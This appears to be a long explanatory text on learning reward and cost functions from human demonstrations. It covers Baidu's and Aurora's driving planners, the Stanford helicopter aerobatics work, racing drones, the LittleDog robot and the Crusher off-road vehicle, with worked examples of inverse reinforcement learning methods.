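Baidu and Aurora both run commercial services with driverless vehicles, and engineers at both companies have described using human driving to learn how to score trajectories. Baidu, the Chinese search company, operates the Apollo Go robotaxis, and Aurora hauls freight by truck in the American Sunbelt. These services go far beyond the road tests of DriveIRL and TreeIRL, but there is much less public evidence about what the learned score contributes.

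The cost in a conventional planner combines weighted terms for features such as jerk, speed and distance to obstacles. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why tuning the weights by hand is slow. An engineer needs results from thousands of driving situations to judge one set of weights. Engineers usually tune the planner for simple situations first, and each harder one may require more tuning and new terms. Baidu's cost used 21 features. With one weight per feature and only three settings for each weight, there would be about 10 billion combinations. Some features also rise and fall together, as delay and left turns do in the three-route town, and this can make the tuned planner less stable.

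Fan and colleagues also saw problems with existing learning methods. Direct imitation needs data from a wide range of situations, suffers from distribution shift, and is hard to maintain when the car drives badly. Ordinary IRL must solve a planning problem after every update. Their framework keeps Baidu's existing planner, trains on recorded driving, and replaces only the cost function, so the car never has to drive on public roads with a half-trained reward.

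### Ranking the human driver above random samples

The method, rank-based conditional IRL, takes a recorded driving situation and generates random trajectories from the same starting point. A small neural network computes a cost for the human trajectory and for each sample, and training adjusts the network to make the human one cheaper. If d is the human trajectory's cost minus the sample's cost, the loss for each pair is

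loss = d if d ≥ 0, and 0.05 × d if d < 0

Suppose the human trajectory has a cost of 3 and two sampled trajectories have costs of 2 and 5. The first sample is wrongly ranked above the human trajectory, which adds 1 to the loss. The second is correctly ranked below it, which subtracts only 0.1. Training therefore mainly corrects samples that still have a lower cost than the human trajectory. The driver doesn't have to be perfect, because the method assumes only that human trajectories rank near the top on average.

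Comparing trajectories within one scene matters because driving differs between scenes. Suppose a driver on a highway stays 40 meters behind the car ahead, while a random sample stays 30 meters behind. On a crowded street, the driver leaves 10 meters and the sample leaves 5. The human leaves more room in both scenes, so any reward that increases with the gap ranks both pairs correctly. But a model can't label each of the four trajectories as human or random from the gap alone, because the highway sample has a larger gap than the city driver.

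Maximum entropy IRL also compares each driven path only with other paths available on the same trip, since the normalizing term Z covers only those paths. Some other methods compare average behavior across all starting points.

Random samples take much less computation than finding the best trajectory after each update, and they show the network bad driving that no expert would demonstrate. However, the human path can outscore them more easily than it can outscore the best trajectory. The planner later searches for the best-scoring trajectory, which may be an odd one unlike any of the samples. Baidu's method also treats the human path itself as the right answer, which made the ride less comfortable in Motional's simulations.

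### Simulations and road tests

Baidu used the method to learn a cost that determined how fast the car would drive along a path that another part of the planner had already chosen. The network evaluated 18 moments of each trajectory and learned how much weight to give each one.

The training data came from at least 1,000 hours of expert driving. After removing frames with no obstacles or changes in speed, the group had 718 million frames and 2.8 billion random samples, about four per frame. The frame count is hard to reconcile with the hours of driving, because 1,000 hours would have to contain about 200 frames per second.

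The group then ran more than 3,400 simulated cases of about two minutes each, including yielding, overtaking and lane changes. For comparison, it trained an adversarial model to label each trajectory as human or random, without pairing trajectories from the same scene. The table shows how often the car stayed within each limit.

| Measure | Rank-based conditional IRL | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
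| No collision | 100% | 100% |
| Speed limit | 100% | 99.49% |
| Forward acceleration and braking | 99.33% | 86.80% |
| Forward jerk | 97.77% | 71.20% |
| Sideways acceleration | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Sideways jerk | 82.77% | 82.57% |

Neither model had a collision, so the test doesn't show that comparing within scenes made the car safer. The model that compared within scenes did speed up and slow down more smoothly. The two models hardly differed on the sideways measures, as expected when the path is already fixed. They used different loss functions, so comparing within scenes may not account for all of the gain in smoothness.

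The more important comparison, with hand-tuned weights, is missing, but other researchers have made it on different planners. In *Driving with Style* (2019), Rosbach, James and colleagues tuned a planner's reward with maximum entropy IRL, and its trajectories were closer to human driving than those produced by an expert's tuning. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) kept the prediction model fixed and varied only the source of the cost. Learned costs again beat manual ones, though maximum entropy IRL was only marginally better than a maximum margin method. Both studies support learning the weights, but the planners were judged largely by similarity to human driving, which is what IRL trains for, so a hand-tuned planner could score worse and still be as safe.

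Baidu's cars drove more than 25,000 miles on the road with the learned reward between April 2 and July 25, 2018. Fan and colleagues report "good performance" but give no takeover rate and no results for the same cars with the old weights.

The planner could already drive before these tests, and IRL was an attempt to improve it. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reports that Baidu had deployed the planner on dozens of vehicles since September 2017 and that it had driven about 42,000 miles by mid-May 2018.

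### What Aurora proposes and ranks

Aurora's design resembles DriveIRL. In *AI Alignment*, a post on the company's website, Bagnell (2024) calls it a Proposer-Ranker architecture. The proposer generates a broad set of behaviors that a truck could physically carry out with its steering, throttle and brakes. The ranker scores them, and the truck starts to follow the best one. The system repeats this many times per second as new sensor data arrive.

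The post doesn't explain how the proposer works. In the patent document *Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2025), Aurora describes a version in which the proposer and the ranker are both learned models that share a backbone. The proposer also forecasts what other road users will do, and the ranker uses these forecasts. In DriveIRL, by contrast, a hand-written program proposed the candidate trajectories.

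The ranker learns mainly from expert human driving. Training fits a reward function of the scene and trajectory that makes the human's choice as probable as possible. Bagnell treats probabilities and rewards as equivalent under the maximum entropy model. If expert drivers brake early in 80% of similar situations and late in 20%, early braking is four times as probable. Its reward must therefore be 1.39 higher, because exp(1.39) is about 4.

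Demonstrations are less useful for rare events. Few expert drivers have met a car coming the wrong way on an interstate, and those who have may not have reacted well. Aurora therefore has people label simulated tests. In a caption in another copy of the post, Bagnell writes that Aurora also uses preference learning, in which experts judge one choice better than another. The ranker combines IRL with a different source of rewards, but Bagnell gives no figures for how much each contributes.

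Fixed safety rules, which Bagnell calls invariants, cover some of the same rare events. For example, the truck must not leave the roadway or avoid one collision by causing another. Suppose the learned reward is 3 for swerving into the next lane and 2 for braking, but there is a car in the next lane. If a rule excludes the swerve, the truck brakes, and an observer might wrongly credit the learned reward with the safe decision. Bagnell says that learning such rules from data would be slower, more expensive and more prone to error than writing them down.

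A patent application with a related aim, *Hybrid Performance Critic for Planning Module's Parameter Tuning in Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (2023), also applies rules before a learned model. A planned trajectory that would cause a collision or break a traffic law gets a worse score than any the model can give. Otherwise, the model scores the trajectory by its similarity to human driving, and the score guides tuning of the planner's weights. In both designs, learning mostly determines the choice among trajectories that the rules already allow.

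### The link to the Pittsburgh taxi study

Bagnell writes that people sometimes call the learning problem behind Aurora's method "Inverse Reinforcement Learning", and he lists maximum entropy IRL and Learning to Search (LEARCH) as the core techniques that Aurora applies. LEARCH grew out of work on robots, including outdoor navigation.

Bagnell helped develop these methods as one of the four researchers behind the Pittsburgh taxi study and a co-author of the 2006 paper on maximum margin planning. He co-founded Aurora and was its chief scientist when he wrote the 2024 post. A speaker biography for NeurIPS's *Invited Talk* (2018) lists him as Aurora's chief technology officer and an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon. Baidu's method draws on the same research, since Fan and colleagues cite both the taxi study and maximum margin planning as possible ways to refine their loss.

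Bagnell also applies the equivalence between probabilities and rewards to language models, treating each possible next word as a proposal. By that definition, almost any model that learns to assign probabilities to options is also learning a reward. Aurora's use of the term "inverse reinforcement learning" therefore describes how it trains the ranker. It isn't evidence that the ranker has learned what drivers care about, or that its scores would work with a different proposer.

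### Commercial use and the learned reward

*Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports that Apollo Go has logged more than 23 million rides and 240 million fully driverless kilometers. All of its operations in mainland China are now fully driverless, and it also carries paying passengers without a driver in Dubai. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's third-quarter results, gives a total of about 34 million autonomous kilometers for the quarter. At that rate, Apollo Go covers the distance of the 2018 road test in less than three hours.

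It is not publicly documented whether any of these cars uses the 2018 reward or a successor to it. Baidu's patent on the method, *Auto-tuning Motion Planning System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Kong and colleagues, 2022), describes a car that ranks sampled trajectories with the learned reward and follows the best one. Baidu applied for the patent in November 2018, a few months after the road test, and received it in January 2022, but the patent does not show that the company uses the method. Baidu's planning may also have changed since 2018. Lucia reports that Liang Wang, the chief architect of Baidu's driving group, said virtual testing helps catch problems before the company deploys "less-predictable end-to-end models" at scale. Such a model might have no separate cost function to tune, although its developers could still use a learned reward in training.

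Aurora operates on a much smaller scale. In May, Aurora (2026) told a California state body that it was hauling freight autonomously in three states. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts its total at 440,000 miles by June. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿*, from the Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026), reports second-quarter revenue of $2 million and a plan to deploy 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. The trucking company Hirschbach plans to add 500 Aurora-equipped trucks in 2027 and 2028 under a memorandum of understanding. Aurora launched its second-generation driverless trucks in July, and *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (FleetOwner, 2026) gives a production target of 1,000 trucks a year.

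The evidence that IRL is part of a product in use is stronger for Aurora than for Baidu, because Bagnell was describing the Aurora Driver, which Aurora sells. The current trucks probably still use a ranker trained partly on human driving, but his post is more than two years old, and Aurora's later patents don't show whether this is still true. One by Bagnell, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026) covers training a model on recorded scenes with candidate paths and reference labels, then using it to control a vehicle. That would suit a learned ranker, but Aurora applied for the patent in 2021. An undated Aurora job advertisement asks for experience in motion planning and gives "cost function design" as an example, which is weak evidence that engineers still write some of the costs by hand.

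Safety figures for a whole service can't measure what the reward contributes either. In November 2026, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC* (2026). That figure, even if right, also depends on the sensors, maps, safety rules and choice of roads. Measuring the reward's contribution would take a test like Motional's, which ran the same tree search with and without the IRL scorer. Baidu could compare learned and hand-tuned weights in the same planner, and Aurora could replace its ranker while keeping the proposer and safety rules. Neither the 2018 paper nor Bagnell's post reports such a test.

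## Teaching a helicopter aerobatics from a pilot's flights

Baidu and Aurora applied learned scores to vehicles that could already generate sensible motions. In helicopter aerobatics, it was hard to write down even one good trajectory. Between 2006 and 2010, Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and their co-workers at Stanford University used a human pilot's flights to teach a radio-controlled helicopter, about 1.4 meters long, to perform flips, loops and whole airshows. Their research drew on Abbeel and Ng's 2004 work on IRL, but most of what the helicopter learned from the pilot was not a reward.

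### Why aerobatics was hard

A helicopter needs constant correction to stay in place, and its motion depends partly on air stirred up by its rotor, which the sensors can't measure. Abbeel, Coates and Ng note in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) that no textbook model accurately predicts a helicopter's motion from its dimensions and specifications alone.

Aerobatic maneuvers are also hard to specify. Partway through a flip, the helicopter is vertical, so its rotor pushes sideways and nothing holds it up. Once upside down, it has to reverse the angle of its blades to climb back to its starting height. An engineer who writes out a flip second by second needs a path that looks like a flip and that this particular helicopter can fly. Checking whether the helicopter can fly it takes an accurate model of the dynamics.

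A skilled pilot can demonstrate the maneuver, but never perfectly, because the helicopter drifts and the timing varies between attempts. Copying the pilot's control inputs was not a promising alternative. *Technical Perspective*, a 2009 commentary on the Stanford work in Communications of the ACM, describes an earlier attempt to learn to fly a small plane by direct imitation, which failed badly because of distribution shift.

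### Why matching features is enough

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 result, that a machine can perform close to an expert without recovering the expert's reward, follows from a short derivation. Let φ(s) be the list of features of state s, and let γ be the discount factor. The feature expectations of a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, are its expected discounted feature totals:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

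If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, w · φ(s), the weights are the same at every step and come outside the sum. The expected total reward is therefore w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward under any weights, including the expert's unknown ones. If the match is only approximate, the difference in reward is

|w · μ(π) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖

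where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that ‖w‖ is at most 1. Suppose a controller differs from the pilot by 0.03 on one feature and by 0.04 on another. The length of the difference is 0.05, so the controller's reward is within 0.05 of the pilot's, whatever the pilot cares about, provided that it depends only on these two features.

Their algorithm looks for such a match as follows:

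1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The result is a list of policies. Picking one at random before each run, with the right probabilities, gives feature expectations close to the expert's. At least one policy on the list also does nearly as well as the expert under the true reward, so a person can inspect them all and choose. (Maximum entropy IRL also matches features but produces a single noisy policy.)

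Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and they calculated how many demonstrations guarantee success. With the 15 features in their driving simulator, guaranteeing a reward within 0.1 per step of the driver's with 95% confidence would take about 19,000 demonstrations. Far fewer were enough in practice. The algorithm imitated five driving styles, including one that aimed to hit other cars, from a single two-minute drive each. They tested the method only in simulation, where a bad policy does no damage.

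### The first flips, rolls and funnels

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reports the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed, along with two kinds of funnel. In a funnel, the helicopter flies sideways in a circle, steeply tilted, with its tail or nose toward the center.

The researchers first learned a model of the helicopter's dynamics. For the flips and rolls, the pilot spent five minutes moving each control back and forth in upright flight, and the researchers used linear regression to estimate how the helicopter's speed, rotation and control inputs affect its acceleration. The model describes forces relative to the helicopter's body and treats gravity separately, so it could also predict inverted flight. The first controllers for the funnels performed poorly, so the researchers added data from their test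 flights to the model and designed new controllers. Two rounds of this were enough. Standard exploration methods would have crashed the helicopter by trying unfamiliar actions to improve the model.

A computer can calculate the best controller exactly if the dynamics are linear and the penalties are squares of the errors. Each correction is then a weighted sum of the current errors. A helicopter's dynamics aren't linear, so the program approximated them with a linear model around the expected path, calculated the best controller for that model, updated the path and repeated the process.

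The reward had 24 features, such as the squared errors in position and orientation and the squared changes in the control inputs. To weight them, the researchers recorded a pilot's flight and ran Abbeel and Ng's IRL algorithm. The weights from its intermediate iterations were "often unsafe to fly," so the researchers chose the weights by hand. They compared the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and raised or lowered the weights on the features that differed most.

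Abbeel and colleagues don't explain why the weights were unsafe, but a possible reason is how the algorithm chooses them. In its simpler version, each new set of weights equals the gap between the pilot's features and those of the best mixture of policies so far. If the mixture matches the pilot on everything except how quickly the controls move, the next reward depends only on control movement. The best policy for that reward could hold the controls still while the helicopter falls.

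For the flip, the researchers spent about an hour setting the weights by hand until the helicopter could flip indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it hadn't done under the human pilot, so they increased the penalty for changing the controls. They used the same weights for the roll.

The tail-in funnel had a radius of 5 meters and a speed of 5.3 meters per second. Over 12 circuits, the helicopter's root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight, was 1.5 meters in position and 15 degrees in heading. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert pilots can keep this up for only one or two circuits. The flips and rolls were reliable but clearly worse than the pilot's.

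### Inferring the flight the pilot meant to make

The 2006 controllers followed target trajectories that the researchers had written by hand. This approach failed for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail toward the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) instead inferred the target trajectory from several imperfect flights.

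Averaging the flights moment by moment would not work. If one recording of a tic-toc is half a swing behind another, the two largely cancel out and the average hardly moves. Even with good timing, the average may be a path that no helicopter can fly. Coates and colleagues therefore treated each recording as a distorted view of one hidden trajectory that the pilot was trying to fly:

recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + slow drift + noise

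The intended states also had to follow the dynamics model approximately, with a correction for errors that showed up consistently across the flights. The algorithm alternated between two calculations:

1. Given a guess about which moments match, it found the most likely intended trajectory and updated its estimates of how noisy each measurement was.
2. Given that trajectory, it stretched or compressed each recording in time to fit it better, using a technique from speech recognition.

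The researchers could also add the kind of advice an instructor gives a student. They specified that a good flip stays in one place and that a loop lies in a vertical plane, and they treated these statements as noisy measurements because no real flip stays exactly in place. The inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although the researchers had not specified that a loop should be round.

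The aligned recordings also made it possible to learn a separate dynamics model for each moment of the maneuver. The general model's predictions of vertical acceleration were off by up to three times the acceleration of gravity in some maneuvers. Air currents and other unmeasured effects are similar each time the helicopter reaches the same point in the maneuver, so data from nearby moments had the most weight in each new model. With a typical setting, data from one second away had 37% of the full weight and data from two seconds away had 2%.

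During flight, the controller planned two seconds ahead and updated the plan 20 times a second. It penalized deviations from the target states, the target controls, and the planned changes in the controls.

The helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt. Its position during rolls varied by about 2.3 meters, compared with 4.6 meters for the earlier system. It also flew a complete airshow, with a position error of 3.29 meters the first time. The error fell to 1.75 meters after the researchers improved the dynamics model with data from the helicopter's own flights.

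Coates and colleagues concluded that the helicopter flew better than the pilot had in the demonstrations, and the pilot agreed. They plotted both sets of flights as evidence but did not calculate the pilot's errors, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The plots show that the helicopter repeated the target more consistently than the pilot did. This is a fair test of precision, although aerobatics judges might also look for other qualities.

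### Landing without an engine

By 2010, teaching the helicopter a new maneuver took less than an hour. After the researchers collected 20 minutes of general flight data, the pilot demonstrated each maneuver about ten times, and the researchers gave the best five or so flights to the algorithm. The helicopter learned a second airshow this way. The researchers also extended the method in two ways.

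In autorotation, a pilot whose engine has failed uses the air rushing through the rotor to keep it spinning, then uses the spinning rotor's energy to slow down just before landing. The researchers set the descent speeds to those typical of the pilot's flights. For the final slowdown, they took the pilot's best demonstration and adjusted it to end with no forward speed. The helicopter made 25 landings with the engine disabled and was never damaged.

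The other extension was chaos, a maneuver in which the helicopter flips over and over while spinning rapidly around its vertical axis. The pilot demonstrated only ordinary flips, and the researchers specified the spin themselves. They changed the controller to follow the tilt of the rotor and ignore where the nose pointed, then added a spin of 320 degrees per second.

### How much of the success was IRL

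The demonstrations contributed to different parts of the system in each set of flights.

| Flights | Dynamics model | Target trajectory | Reward weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and rolls, 2006 | Learned from the pilot's control movements | Written by hand | Chosen by hand, adjusted after comparison with the pilot |
| Funnels, 2006 | Learned from the pilot's flights and test flights | Written by hand | Chosen by hand with the pilot's flight as a guide |
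| Tic-toc and airshows, 2008–2010 | Learned, with a separate model for each moment | Inferred from several flights, with some advice | Chosen by hand |
| Engine-off landings | Learned from powered and unpowered flights | Partly set by hand, partly from the pilot's best flight | Chosen by hand |
| Chaos | Learned | Flips from demonstrations, spin set by hand | Chosen by hand |

IRL in the strict sense contributed very little. It was used directly only once, in 2006, and the researchers replaced the weights it produced. The idea of comparing features with the pilot's was still of some use in guiding their choices. For the later maneuvers, Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well, so inferring the exact weights would have added little. The range was probably wide because the inferred trajectory was already close to one the helicopter could fly.

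Communications of the ACM took a broader view and described the later work as IRL. The demonstrations supplied the target trajectory, which is part of the reward because the reward penalizes distance from it. Abbeel and colleagues sometimes used similar language, and the 2010 paper has a section on learning a reward function from multiple demonstrations. But the same paper contrasts its method with IRL, which extracts a reward "rather than a trajectory."

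The narrower definition is more useful here because a trajectory and a reward generalize differently. Abbeel and Ng made this point in 2004 about a robot arm that followed a demonstrated path under a squared penalty for deviating from it. They objected that this works only when the task is to reproduce the path, whereas a highway driver meets different traffic each time. The helicopter method is a much more capable version of the robot arm's. It produced excellent copies of what the pilot intended, but a trajectory inferred for one airshow can't be used to score a different one. For new missions, Abbeel and colleagues proposed learning a library of short maneuvers and using a planner to order them.

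The learned dynamics and the inferred trajectories account for most of the success. Relearning the dynamics cut the airshow error by 47% without a new target trajectory. The tic-toc result shows the value of a target the helicopter can fly, although the successful version also had better dynamics models than the failed attempts.

### Racing drones and hand-written rewards

Later work on agile flight moved mainly to quadrotors (four-rotor drones) and to reinforcement learning in simulation. A 2009 article in Communications of the ACM argued that ordinary reinforcement learning would not suit helicopter aerobatics because the helicopter would crash too often early in training and because even the experimenters didn't know the reward function. Training in simulation avoids real crashes, and the reward for racing is easy to write.

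*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) presented Swift, a drone that beat human champions. According to The Decoder's *AI drone soars to victory in races against human champions*, training rewarded Swift for moving toward the center of the next gate while keeping the gate in view. *Swift, an AI Drone Pilot, Beats the Best Human Pilots* reports that the drone won by half a second and trained for about an hour on a desktop PC.

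A progress reward is simple to calculate. If the drone is 10 meters from a gate at one step and 9.4 meters away at the next, it gets a reward of 0.6. The total for reaching the gate is the same by any path, but training normally discounts later rewards, so arriving sooner is worth more. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes its reward as "hand-designed to reflect the task objective," with terms for progress, passing through gates and avoiding fast rotation. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026) uses a very similar reward. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones learned both fast flight and overtaking from a reward simply for winning the race. In all of these cases, people chose the reward and didn't need to infer it from a pilot.

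Even some planners that use no reinforcement learning have adopted this type of objective. *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (2025) replaces the usual penalty for leaving a target path with a measure of progress toward the gates. In the Stanford method, by contrast, the target path was the most important thing the helicopter learned from the pilot.

Racing results have improved quickly. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a drone that won the 2025 autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, reaching 100 kilometers per hour. The drone's neural network sends commands directly to the motors. People could still win some races. In January, DroneDJ (2026) reported that the champion Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone in the last race of a best-of-nine final, after the drone clipped a gate. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues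 (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have since trained drones together to race safely close to one another.

A policy trained with a good reward can still fail in a new environment. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) report that racing policies trained in one environment often crash immediately in another. The reward for reaching the next gate still describes the task on the new course, but the policy has learned to reach gates only on the old one.

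Demonstrations are still useful in agile flight. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) describes how researchers use them to give reinforcement learning a better starting point or keep it close to expert behavior. In both cases, the system imitates the expert directly to help it learn from a reward that someone has already written.

Reinforcement learning can also produce aerobatics. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a real drone that repeatedly flew upside down through a moving gate. But style is harder to score than race time. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found that hand-written rewards for acrobatics agreed with human judgment only 60.7% of the time. They used preference learning, which lets people train a drone without being able to fly the maneuvers themselves, as long as they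 can recognize a good flight. Their method reached 88.4% of the performance of a hand-shaped reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference learning method, and the resulting policies flew complex maneuvers on a real quadrotor.

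## Learning terrain costs for a walking robot and off-road vehicles

The Stanford pilot could demonstrate a whole maneuver, but even an expert finds it hard to choose every footstep for a four-legged robot crossing a field of rocks. Roboticists usually left that job, and the similar one of driving off-road, to a planner, which gives each small patch of ground a cost and searches for the footsteps or route with the lowest total. The search algorithms already worked well, but it was much harder to set the costs, for instance to decide how much dense brush a vehicle should drive through to avoid a small ditch.

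Early off-road systems only marked ground as passable or impassable. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) explains that this makes a robot either too aggressive or too cautious, because slopes, ditches and bushes are passable to varying degrees. A continuous cost allows finer choices, but engineers have to set it, usually by trial and error. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon instead used IRL to infer this cost from experts' advice and demonstrations.

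### Advice on paths and footsteps for LittleDog

LittleDog is a small quadruped that Boston Dynamics built for Learning Locomotion, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. It weighs about 3 kilograms and has 15-centimeter legs. Every team had the same robot and competed on software. A motion capture system tracked the robot and the teams had scanned models of the terrain, so the program tested planning and control but hardly tested perception.

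In 2007, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng, in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, divided the task into levels. One planner chooses a path for the center of the body, another chooses footholds along it, and a controller moves the 12 joints. A person can then give advice at each level separately, by drawing a good path for the body or by pointing out a better foothold after the robot steps somewhere bad. Each piece of advice becomes an inequality:

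cost(drawn path) ≤ cost(any other path) − 1 + slack

cost(suggested foothold) ≤ cost(any other foothold in reach) − 1 + slack

The slack lets the algorithm violate imperfect advice for a penalty. There are too many possible paths to list, so the algorithm starts with none. It finds the best weights for the current inequalities, runs the path planner, and adds the planner's path as a new inequality if that path violates the expert's advice. It repeats this until it finds no more violations.

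Both levels share one set of weights, because the cost of a body position is the average cost of the footholds around the feet's normal positions. A patch with one excellent foothold and many poor ones therefore gets a high cost in path planning, even though the robot would use only the excellent one. Kolter and colleagues note that a minimum or maximum might suit some problems better, but the average worked well on the robot.

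Kolter and Ng (2010), in *The Stanford LittleDog*, list 25 features for each foothold. Twenty describe the slope and unevenness of the ground at four scales. Most of the other five concern the robot, including whether its leg would hit something and how stable a triangle its other three feet form.

The training data consisted of one path and 20 footholds on a single board with obstacles up to 8 centimeters high. Collecting it took about 10 minutes. The researchers then tested the robot on a board with obstacles up to 11.7 centimeters high, more than three-quarters of the length of the robot's legs. The table shows the crossing times.

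| Advice used | Training board | Test board |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footholds | 31.03 s | 35.25 s |
| Footholds only | 33.46 s | 45.70 s |
| Path only | Fell | Fell |
| None | 40.25 s | Fell |

The foothold advice accounted for most of the improvement. Without the path advice, the robot still crossed the test board but took a very roundabout route. Neither paper says how many attempts these times are based on. Two of the times are different in the 2010 paper, probably because of copying errors, since they repeat numbers from neighboring entries.

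Kolter and colleagues had earlier spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand. None of their attempts did significantly better than the learned controller, and many did much worse. They give no crossing times for the hand-tuned versions, but the saving in effort is large enough to matter even if the best of those versions performed about as well.

DARPA officially tested the complete Stanford system on terrain boards that the teams could try only a few times beforehand. In the second phase, the robot averaged 6.3 centimeters per second, the fastest of six teams. In the third phase, which had higher obstacles, it completed all 18 runs on the six standard terrains and seven of nine runs on three optional ones. It beat the target speed of 7.2 centimeters per second on only three of the six standard terrains.

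The learned costs were only one reason for these results. In a separate experiment on a difficult board, a better method of moving the feet and body between footholds raised successful crossings from seven in ten to ten in ten. Most of the extra speed in the third phase came from trotting and maneuvers designed for particular obstacles.

### Raise the planner's route, lower the expert's

The inequality for paths came from maximum margin planning, which the Google Maps study later included as a special case. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) showed how to learn costs that make a planner's best route mimic an expert's. The algorithm runs the planner, raises the cost of the kinds of ground its route crosses, and lowers the cost of the kinds the expert's route crosses. If both routes cross the same amount of grass, the two changes to the cost of grass cancel.

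In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid with two rows and five columns. It starts at the left end of the bottom row and its goal is at the right end, with three cells of bushes in between. The top row is all grass. The robot can move only up, down or sideways, so it can cross the bushes or go around over five cells of grass. The expert goes around. Every cell starts with a cost of 1, and each cell on a route changes the cost of its type of ground by 0.05.

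| Updates so far | Cost of grass | Cost of bushes | Total through bushes | Total around | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | Through |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 3.45 | 3.75 | Through |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 3.90 | 2.50 | Around |

The planner now chooses the expert's route, but a slightly longer detour on another map might change its choice. Maximum margin planning therefore makes training harder than the real task by lowering the cost of every cell that the expert avoided. With a reduction of 0.5 per cell, the route through the bushes costs 3.90 − 1.50 = 2.40 during training, so the planner chooses it again. A third update brings grass to 0.25 and bushes to 1.45. The planner then goes around the bushes even with the reduction, and the true gap between the two routes has grown from 1.40 to 3.10.

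This update is close to the one in maximum entropy IRL, except that it uses the planner's single best route instead of an average over all routes. Using a single route was a disadvantage in Google Maps, where different people choose different roads. It matters less for a robot that needs one good route and doesn't have to predict how often people would take each alternative.

One more update of the same size would bring the cost of grass to zero, and many planners require positive costs. LEARCH, the successor to maximum margin planning, avoids this by updating the logarithm of the cost rather than the cost itself. Adding 0.15 to the logarithm multiplies the cost by 1.16, and ten such additions multiply it by about 4.5. Costs can therefore vary widely between good and bad ground but never reach zero.

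LEARCH also removes the need for a fixed cost formula. As Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell explain in *Learning to Search* (2009), LEARCH labels cells on the planner's route +1 and cells on the expert's route −1 in each round. It then trains a standard regression method, such as a neural network or a set of decision trees, to predict these labels from the cells' features, and adds a fraction of the prediction to the log-cost. For satellite maps, a mostly linear cost with a few simple trees worked best, because more flexible models fitted the training routes more closely but did worse on new routes.

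Routes drawn by people can also be longer than any positive terrain costs would justify. If an expert takes a very wide detour around a rock on uniform grass, a shorter way around crosses less of the same grass, so its total cost is lower however small the positive cost of grass. The algorithm then keeps lowering the cost of grass without ever matching the expert. Ratliff and colleagues fixed this by comparing the proportions of each kind of ground on the two routes instead of the totals. Both routes are then 100% grass, so the cost of grass doesn't change. This balanced version did clearly better on routes drawn by experts, but Silver and colleagues found little difference on routes generated by a planner, which suggests that balancing corrects for human imprecision.

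Ratliff and colleagues also used LEARCH on a LittleDog at Carnegie Mellon. An expert steered the robot over rough terrain by remote control, and the program learned to choose each next foothold from 961 candidates. It learned the expert's preference for stable cracks in the rock. The researchers published pictures of predicted footholds but no crossing times or fall counts, so their results can't be compared with Stanford's.

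### Planning Crusher's routes from satellite images

The largest trials of these methods were on Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle that Carnegie Mellon developed for DARPA. It can drive over boulders and through ditches and dense vegetation. Crusher planned its long-range route from satellite images and aerial laser scans, then adjusted it as its own cameras and lasers revealed more. It needed a cost function for both the overhead data and the data from its own sensors.

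For the overhead data, an expert drew example routes on a satellite image. Different routes drawn on the same image produced different behavior, such as staying on roads or near trees. *Solving Real Problems on a Real System* describes an earlier experiment in which examples of "stealthy" driving taught a planner to prefer routes under vegetation.

Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008), in *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, reported over 300 kilometers of autonomous driving with learned maps. The total later passed 600 kilometers in sponsor-monitored trials, on courses of up to 20 kilometers across the United States. LEARCH became the default way to make Crusher's overhead maps in 2007 and 2008. This shows that the learned maps were good enough for regular use, but showing that they were better than engineers' maps requires a comparison.

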